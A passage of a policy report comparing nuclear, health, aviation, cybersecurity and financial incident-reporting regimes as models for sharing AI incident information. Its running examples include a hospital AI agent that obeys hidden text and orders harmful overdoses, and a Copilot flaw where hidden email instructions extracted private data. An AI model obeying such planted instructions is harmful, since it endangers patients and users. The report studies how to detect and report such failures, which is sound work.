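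Nuclear companies have an unusually strong reason to help one another, because an accident at one can put all the others out of business. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants, although no German company had done anything wrong. AI developers would also suffer from a disaster at a competitor, but for now they may gain more by taking its customers.

### The seven-level scale and Fukushima

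The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990, tells the public how serious an event is.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public receives more radiation than the yearly limit |
| 2 | Incident | Loss of power at Forsmark, 2006 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire at Vandellòs in Spain, 1989 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura in Japan, 1999 |
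| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

Officials rate a nuclear event by its effects on people and the environment, by the damage inside the plant, and by how many safety measures failed. The highest of these three ratings becomes the event's overall rating. An event that hurts nobody can still reach level 3 if no safety measures were left to prevent an accident, so the public can compare a near miss with real accidents on the same scale.

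Each country rates its own events, and the first rating is provisional. Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on March 12, 2011, the day after the earthquake, and raised it to level 5 on March 18. By then, France's regulator had already said publicly that the accident looked like level 6. Japan raised the rating to level 7 on April 12.

Most of the radiation from Fukushima had escaped in March, and the accident had not become worse by April, when Japan finally estimated how much had been released. Its estimates of 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, a measure of radioactivity, were far above the level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands. They were only about 7 and 12 percent of the Chernobyl release, but both accidents are rated level 7 because the scale goes no higher. Many people heard that Fukushima was now another Chernobyl, and others concluded that the government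 had hidden the danger for a month.

The low early ratings did not delay the evacuation, because on March 12, without waiting for a higher rating, Japan ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave. The harm was mainly to public trust. Japan's regulator had rated only the damage it could confirm, but the public took the rating as a judgement of how bad the accident might get. The regulator could have published a range, such as "at least level 4, possibly level 6 or 7", and said which measurement would determine the level.

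### Which features AI could use

The table lists what each feature depended on and the nearest thing that AI has.

| Feature | What it relied on | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Focal points | Offices with expertise and access to ministers | AI institutes in some countries, few with the authority to send a warning |
| List of events always notified | Laboratory tests that identify a disease | Good for stolen model weights, poor for loss of control |
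| Four questions | Patients whom doctors can see | Good for injuries, poor for manipulation |
| 24-hour rule | Officials who have recognised an event | Easy to copy, but no help with detection |
| Verification of unofficial reports | WHO staff and a duty to reply | The OECD's Monitor collects news, but no government has to answer it |
| Notification by the country of origin | Known sites, licensed operators and radiation that neighbours can measure | Known developers, but usually no licences and no outside measurement |
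| Confidential operating experience | Similar reactors and regulators who can read the reports | The Frontier Model Forum, which has no government members |
| Event scale | Measured releases and known layers of safety | Proposed severity scales with few agreed measurements |

Focal points are the easiest feature to copy because they require no agreement about science. An Australian focal point with the functions set out in the health regulations would have had to forward OpenAI's email to the AI Safety Institute, which heard about the breach nine days late. A list of such offices would also have given OpenAI a better address for the email. The British example suggests a possible weakness, since an officer who needs a ministry's approval may lose a day waiting for it.

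Annex 2 of the health rules also sensibly counts an unknown cause of illness as a reason to notify. The AI criteria that Gomez and colleagues proposed start instead with whether AI contributed. Under the health questions, the eleven overdoses at the hospital could qualify as a serious and unusual event on the first day, before anyone had examined the AI agent. Hospitals often make mistakes with drugs, so a version for AI would still need some sign that an AI system was involved, but a suspicion should be enough.

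The Congolese samples tested negative because the test was for the wrong virus, and the result made officials doubt that they had an Ebola outbreak at all. An AI institute could make a similar mistake if it tested the hospital's agent a week after the developer had replaced the faulty version. Investigators who report a negative finding should therefore always state which version they tested.

WHO's power to demand an answer from governments would be the most useful addition to the arrangements for sharing AI incident information. When researchers found thousands of posts by AI agents on a German wiki, no international body could ask the American government to find out whose agents they were. This power would be harder to use for AI, because a health ministry can ask its own hospitals, while a government would have to get the answer from a private company. A 24-hour deadline for governments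 will therefore achieve little unless they can compel developers to reply even faster.

When a country reports an outbreak, its own airports and exporters lose business, but a country that reports harm from an imported AI system loses very little, because any restrictions would fall on a developer abroad. The victims' governments should therefore be fairly willing to report, while the developer's government may prefer not to. The health rules already ask countries to report dangers that arrive from elsewhere, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods, within 24 hours where practicable. A similar rule for imported AI systems would place the duty to report on the governments that lose least by reporting.

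The Early Notification Convention makes the country where a nuclear accident began responsible for warning others. A similar rule for AI would require the developer's country to warn others about a danger that began there, even if nobody at home was hurt. This matters most when a model is stolen or an agent escapes. The country where the harm occurs also needs a duty to report it, because either government may be the only one with evidence.

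Either duty would need someone to receive and check the messages. WHO and the IAEA have doctors, engineers and decades of contacts in health ministries and nuclear agencies. AI has no comparable secretariat, and the most technically able bodies are national institutes that answer to their own governments. Trust in a secretariat is also easy to lose. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) reports that WHO's budget had fallen by about 21 percent, after the United States gave notice that it would leave. A small office that only maintains a contact list, authenticates messages and forwards them would be easier to protect than one that also judges who was at fault.

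The nuclear scale could help with near misses, which fit awkwardly into the AI criteria. Suppose an AI agent orders a lethal dose, every earlier check fails, and a nurse throws the dose away. On a scale built like the nuclear one, this would rate fairly high for failed safeguards and zero for harm. Hospitals would first have to agree on which safeguards to count, such as limits on the agent's permissions and a pharmacist's review, but that is easier than measuring the psychological harm a chatbot does.

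### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

Many experts think that comparisons between AI and nuclear technology do more harm than good. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also easier to copy and harder to detect than reactors and uranium, which inspectors can count and weigh. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than international institutions can respond. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while hardly anyone doubted the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

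These objections are strong against an "IAEA for AI" that would inspect laboratories and verify that nobody is building a forbidden model. Even in the nuclear field, the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules. Hatz found that most analyses of the idea stress its limits, and that many researchers prefer combining parts of several institutions.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the United States proposed in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. Countries that are behind in AI would probably also reject a plan that froze the present ranking.

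A more practical reply is that the procedures of warning systems can work for AI even though the hazards differ. The duty officer in Vienna does not need to understand fission to check that a message is authentic and forward it to the right countries. Sending an incomplete first report and updating it later would work as well for an escaped AI agent as for a damaged reactor. The health regulations support this argument, because they use much the same procedures for viruses, which have little in common with radiation.

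But governments also had a reason to follow the procedures, because other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders. The Soviet Union could not keep Chernobyl secret once the wind had carried radioactive material to Sweden, and every government since has known that its neighbours have detectors. A government that hides the theft of an AI model is much less likely to be found out. The ruthenium case suggests that detection does not guarantee honesty, but without it, a duty to notify depends mostly on goodwill. AI incident reporting would need substitutes for the detectors, such as protection for employees who report incidents, or outside access to developers' logs.

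Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. A notice that an AI accident has happened reveals far less than an explanation of how a model's safeguards work, so governments could agree to share notices first.

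Countries may still find it harder to agree than they did in 1986. Many of those that negotiated the nuclear convention had reactors and were also downwind of another country's, so they stood to receive warnings as well as give them. The duty to report dangers from frontier AI would fall mainly on the United States and China, while most other countries would only receive the warnings. Those countries can offer access to their markets in return. A group of them could require any developer that sells there to report serious faults directly to their focal points, whether or not its own government had signed an agreement.

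## What aviation, cybersecurity and finance offer

Governments wrote the health and nuclear rules mainly for one another. Most of the evidence about AI incidents belongs to private companies, so aviation, cybersecurity and finance may offer closer precedents. Companies in these fields compete and fear lawsuits, but they still learn from one another's failures.

### Who investigates an air accident

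Suppose an aircraft made by a Brazilian company, registered in Ireland and flown by a Kenyan airline crashes in Indonesia. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires Indonesia to open an inquiry, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) sets out who else takes part.

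Indonesia must quickly notify Ireland, Kenya and Brazil, even if it lacks some of the facts. Each may send a representative. Brazil's representative can bring engineers from the manufacturer, who probably understand the aircraft better than anyone in Indonesia. The representatives can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join discussions about the cause, but Indonesia's investigator stays in charge. For all but the smallest aircraft, Brazil must take part if Indonesia asks.

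The table applies these roles to the hospital's eleven overdoses.

| Role in aviation | Who has it | Equivalent in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | The country where the accident happens | The hospital's country |
| State of Registry | The country that registered the aircraft | No real equivalent, because most AI systems are on no national register |
| State of the Operator | The country where the airline has its main business | The hospital's country for the agent; the developer's country for the model it runs for customers |
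| State of Design | The country of the company responsible for the design | The developer's country |
| State of Manufacture | The country of the company that did the final assembly | The country of whoever connected the model to the pharmacy system |
| States whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | Their home countries, with narrower rights | The home countries of any foreign patients |
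| Other states that help | Any country that supplies information, facilities or experts on request | The data centre's country, or a country whose AI institute tested the model |

The most valuable right here is the one that lets the hospital's country call on the State of Design. At present, that country can only ask the developer's government for help, and it may get no answer.

Annex 13 also requires the State of Registry or the State of the Operator to notify the State of Occurrence, the country where the incident took place, if that country is unaware of a serious incident. A similar rule for AI would have required the US government to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but only once OpenAI had told the US government.

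Aviation's model fits AI least well when an incident happens in many countries at once. An aircraft crashes in one country, but a faulty AI agent could hurt patients in twenty, and each country would have its own claim to investigate. Annex 13 allows a country to delegate an investigation to another country or to a regional organisation. Governments could agree in advance when to delegate AI investigations, so that one team can compare all the cases.

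Investigators would also need evidence from outside the model. Annex 13 has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft since November 26, 2026, and the evidence in those cases includes the pilot's control station and the data link as well as the aircraft. For the hospital's agent, the evidence would include its permissions, its tools and the document it read.

### Findings without blame

Investigations under Annex 13 have only one purpose, which is to prevent accidents. Each country needs an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, and any attempt to assign blame has to happen in separate proceedings. Investigators normally keep witness statements, cockpit recordings and their own opinions out of those proceedings. A designated authority can release them only if it decides that the benefit of doing so outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

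Prosecutors can still request a record from its original owner. In an AI case, the police could demand the developer's logs, but they normally couldn't use what an engineer had told the safety investigators.

Investigators can keep some evidence confidential and still publish their findings. ICAO recommends a preliminary report within 30 days for accidents that attract great public attention. The other countries involved then get at least 30 days to comment on a draft of the final report, and the investigators have to include or append any comments they receive. They should publish the final report within a year if possible. Otherwise, they should publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

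Investigators can recommend a safety measure at any stage of an investigation. A government that receives a recommendation has 90 days to explain what it will do or why it will do nothing. A similar rule could help an AI institute that found the hidden-text fault, because a foreign government can currently ignore its advice without giving a reason.

The system has failed in ways that matter for AI. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its software relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Another crew had survived the same problem in the same aircraft the day before. Indonesia published a preliminary report within a month, and the US regulator ordered a change to the flight manual, but airlines kept flying the model. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia for much the same reason, killing 157 people. China grounded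 the model the next day, two days before the United States, which had approved the design.

Investigators can explain a fault, but it is up to a regulator to stop people from using the product, and the developer's own government may be slow to do so. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also can't force a country to publish its final report on a crash. Three years after an airliner crashed in southern China in 2022, killing 132 people, China had still not released one.

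### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

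The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided to pay for a national reporting system and asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA did so because pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that can punish them. The system, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify them. If a report reveals a hazard, the analysts alert an organisation that can deal with it.

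NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. An AI institute planning a similar system would need enough staff to read many reports that lead to no alert.

The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can also usually avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, unless the FAA has found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. These protections give pilots an incentive to report their mistakes quickly.

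It is hard to measure how many lives ASRS has saved because, as NASA acknowledges, nobody can count the accidents it has prevented. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) credits ASRS with contributing to a 95 percent fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved too. Better evidence comes from particular changes, such as the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, which drew heavily on ASRS reports.

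American railways copied the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs both systems. But Wei and Heim cite figures showing that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined the railway version by 2022, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think ASRS succeeded partly because the FAA worked with the industry early on to design it, so a neutral host and a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to make a reporting system succeed.

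An AI version of aviation's reporting programmes could have helped before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's leaders did not realise how significant its agents' messages were. An outside analyst with similar reports from other companies might have recognised this. Wei and Heim are unsure that the model would transfer. AI developers compete more fiercely over technical information than airlines do, their staff have almost no unions to help run such programmes, and AI can cause harm in many industries. A regulator that works as closely with AI companies as the FAA does with airlines might also start to serve their interests.

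Two other differences seem at least as important. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so a regulator's promise not to punish them gives them little reason to report. They have more to fear from their employers, who could dismiss or sue them for revealing secrets, so a reporting system for AI incidents would need to protect them legally if they report. Removing names also hides less when only five or six companies could have had the incident, so analysts might have to hold some reports until they had several similar ones.

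### What nine industries have in common

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They described each system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for ASRS and for the EU's future rule for high-risk AI systems.

| Dimension | Options | ASRS | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
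|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Mostly aviation staff, to an agency that doesn't regulate them | Companies, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Mainly safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Harm |
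| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | The regulator knows the company |
| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and publication without names | Regulatory action and sharing within the EU |

Their main finding is that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering information if it can lead to a fine. A country that wants both probably needs two systems. Mandatory systems usually cover severe harm, and voluntary ones collect near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and less than 1 percent caused major harm.

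They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation employees, according to Wei and Heim.

Badly written definitions let companies avoid reporting. Some US states used to exempt the theft of encrypted data from reporting, and companies didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage reporting. In one survey, 72 percent of doctors said they would have been more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report.

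Wei and Heim did not try to calculate the cost of AI reporting, so their study does not show that it would be worth the cost. They also chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so they can say less about why reporting fails to become established in other industries.

### Response teams and the Traffic Light Protocol

In November 1988, a student's program called the Morris worm spread through thousands of computers, and their administrators struggled to coordinate a response. The US government soon funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Other countries and companies formed their own, and in 1990 several teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members in more than 100 countries.

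A national cybersecurity team receives reports of attacks, warns organisations at home and contacts its counterparts abroad. The teams usually need no treaty for this, because their staff know whom to call and often know one another. They already handle some AI incidents. Thailand's team, for example, passed on news of the attack on Hugging Face. Governments could add AI institutes to the teams' contact lists now, which would be quicker than building a separate network. But the teams specialise in attacks, so AI accidents would be outside their usual work.

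Politics affects even these technical contacts. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022. An AI network with the same rules could lose contact with a country just when the network's members most need to warn one another.

FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass on a message:

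- **Red:** only the people who receive it directly
- **Amber+Strict:** people in the recipient's organisation who need to know
- **Amber:** the same people, and clients who need to know
- **Green:** the wider security community, but not the public
- **Clear:** anyone

The hospital's developer could send the exact hidden text to other developers under Amber+Strict. It could describe the danger to suppliers under Amber, so that they could warn the hospitals they serve. It could share advice to stop the agent from changing doses under Clear. The labels have no legal force, and a court can still order someone to hand over a Red message. A recipient who ignores a label mainly risks receiving no more warnings. AI companies and institutes could adopt the labels immediately.

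### One number for each flaw

Security teams also need to know that they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw a number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in software that thousands of other programs contain. An engineer anywhere can search for that number to find the affected versions and the fix. More than 500 approved organisations, including many software companies, can assign numbers for flaws within their areas, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

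The handling of that flaw also shows why it matters who is told first. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately to the software's maintainers. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for not telling the ministry promptly. Chinese rules require companies to report such flaws to the ministry within 48 hours, possibly before a repair exists, and outside experts worry that the state could exploit the flaws before they are fixed. A rule for AI could require early notice of a danger without the instructions for reproducing it.

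AI products can already get CVE numbers. In 2025 Microsoft assigned one to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let instructions hidden in an email extract private data. The hospital's agent might qualify too. But a CVE number is most useful when a company can name the faulty versions and release a repair, and Wei and Heim note that developers may not be able to fix AI safety problems so easily within a model. If every current model sometimes obeys hidden text, the hospital would learn little about its own risk from a single number for that weakness. Identifiers for model behaviour would need a test that different laboratories can repeat with similar results.

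The catalogue is also under strain, partly because AI models now find flaws quickly. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports a projection of about 96,000 new entries for 2026, roughly twice the 2025 total. In IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026), a security manager at GitHub said the quality of entries had fallen. The US government has announced an AI-powered clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider its promises overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to repair first. A registry of AI incidents would need a similar way to sort reports before they became too numerous to read.

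### The funding scare of 2025

Organisations around the world use the CVE catalogue, but a single US agency, CISA, sponsors it. In April 2025, MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the catalogue, warned that its contract was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that existing entries would stay online but that MITRE would add no new ones after April 16. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last moment, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*.

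Others immediately began preparing alternatives. A member of the programme's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, and Luxembourg's response centre launched a decentralised system of identifiers, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract, and the programme now appears to have a protected place in CISA's budget, Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. But IT Brew reported that in spring 2026 a board member from Intel still described funding as a large problem. Even a secure contract may not provide enough money for such a fast-growing catalogue.

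An AI incident registry would be safer if several governments paid for it and more than one country held a complete copy. The copies should use the same incident numbers from the start. Separate registries with their own numbers would be a poor substitute, because nobody could easily tell whether two entries described the same incident.

### When a bank has to report

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to report major failures of their computer systems, including attacks. These are the main thresholds:

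| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of those who use the service, or more than 100,000 |
| Transactions | More than 10% of the daily average, by number or value |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical service |
| Spread | Effects in at least two member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Harm to a company's reputation or data can also count. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of the thresholds, or if an attacker gains access to a critical service in a way that could cause data losses. The company must send a first report within four hours of deciding that an incident is major, and within 24 hours of learning of it. European supervisors then judge whether the incident matters to other member states and, if so, notify them.

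DORA also requires companies to report smaller incidents as one major incident if at least two happen within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most companies must check for such patterns every month.

Suppose a bank's AI agent pays some bills twice. In January this costs €40,000 in France, in March €45,000 in Belgium, and in May €30,000 in France. None of the three incidents crosses a threshold by itself. Together they cost €115,000 and affect two member states, so if the payment service is critical, the bank has to report them.

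This window is much longer than the 30 days that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI incidents with a shared technical cause. But each bank groups only its own incidents, so a similar rule for AI would not connect overdoses at different hospitals.

Percentage thresholds like DORA's also work better for banks than for AI developers. A bank knows how many clients it has and how many payments failed. A developer may know how many people use its model but not how many patients depend on one hospital's AI agent. The hospital does know that number, so these thresholds would suit organisations that deploy AI.

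European supervisors can also oversee technology suppliers that banks depend on, and in November 2025 they named 19 critical ones. Banks in the EU can keep using a non-EU supplier on the list only if it has a subsidiary there. Governments without a frontier developer could use market access in the same way. It is not yet clear how well DORA works, because it is new and the individual reports are confidential.

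### A common format for financial incidents

A bank operating in thirty countries may have to report the same failure on many different forms. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators from the largest economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It has about 100 items, roughly half of them optional, and a machine-readable version. A company can use the same structure for its first report, its updates and its final report.

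Regulators can choose whether to adopt FIRE, and those that do can keep their own rules on which incidents companies must report and how quickly. This makes agreement easier, and the OECD took the same approach with its format for AI incidents. But a bank saves work only if many of its regulators adopt FIRE.

Gupta and colleagues argue that DORA and the Financial Stability Board's guidelines neglect the particular risks of AI in trading. Banks report trading failures to regulators in confidence, so public AI incident databases miss them. Gupta and colleagues propose a global database that only regulators could add to, with 15 mandatory fields. It would give price and volume changes as percentages and leave out dates, so that readers could not easily identify the company.

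The test used only 2,999 synthetic incidents, so it doesn't show that regulators would contribute or that companies would stay anonymous. Leaving out every date is also a serious drawback, because an analyst could not tell whether two failures happened in the same week or apply a rule like DORA's six-month limit. Regulators could keep the exact dates among themselves and publish only the year.

### Whether old lessons go stale

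An aircraft model can stay in service for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. A final report that appears a year after the overdoses might describe a model that nobody uses. A finding about last year's agent may also not apply to this year's, even if both use the same model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability increasingly depends on how people run a model after training, for example by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools.

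Old measurements of an AI agent may not hold for its successor. If an agent obeyed hidden text in eight out of a hundred trials, for example, its successor may do so at a different rate. This is a reason to publish early findings, as air accident investigators do, instead of waiting for a complete account.

But many lessons concern the arrangements around a model and can still apply when the model is replaced. Researchers described the danger of hidden instructions in 2022, and the AI institutes were still studying it in agents in 2025, after several generations of models. A hospital that learned to have a pharmacist approve every dose change would be safer whichever model it used. Similarly, the 1981 cockpit rule has outlasted most of the aircraft flying when it was introduced.

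Faults can also remain dangerous after a fix exists. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt hospitals and companies that had not installed the patch. A hospital may keep an old AI model because replacing it is expensive, and a developer can't withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded. Each published lesson should therefore state which parts probably apply to other versions and systems.

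### What AI could copy

| Feature | What AI already has | What it could copy now | What the rest depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation:** roles for several countries | Ad hoc requests for help | A list of whom to notify and invite | Investigators with a right to see developers' logs |
| **Aviation:** investigation without blame | Australia's plan to protect prompt disclosure | Separate handling of witness statements | Independent investigation bodies |
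| **Aviation:** publication and replies | Companies' own reports and timetables | Preliminary reports within 30 days and replies within 90 | Laws, if companies or governments refuse |
| **Aviation:** confidential staff reports | Some whistleblower protection | A small trial with a neutral host | Protection from employers and enough companies to hide the source |
| **Cybersecurity:** response teams | Teams that handle attacks involving AI | Shared contact lists with AI institutes | Staff who understand AI accidents without an attacker |
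| **Cybersecurity:** Traffic Light Protocol | Labels that already suit AI warnings | All of it | Recipients who respect the labels |
| **Cybersecurity:** shared identifiers | CVE numbers for some flaws in AI products | One number for each incident, with product versions | Repeatable tests of model behaviour and secure funding |
| **Finance:** thresholds by share of clients affected | Mostly thresholds based on serious harm | Thresholds for hospitals and other deployers | Better data on who uses each model |
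| **Finance:** grouping by cause | A narrow EU rule for widespread infringements | A six-month check within each company | A central body that can compare companies |
| **Finance:** common format | The OECD's 29 criteria | The same structure for first, updated and final reports | Regulators that agree to use it |
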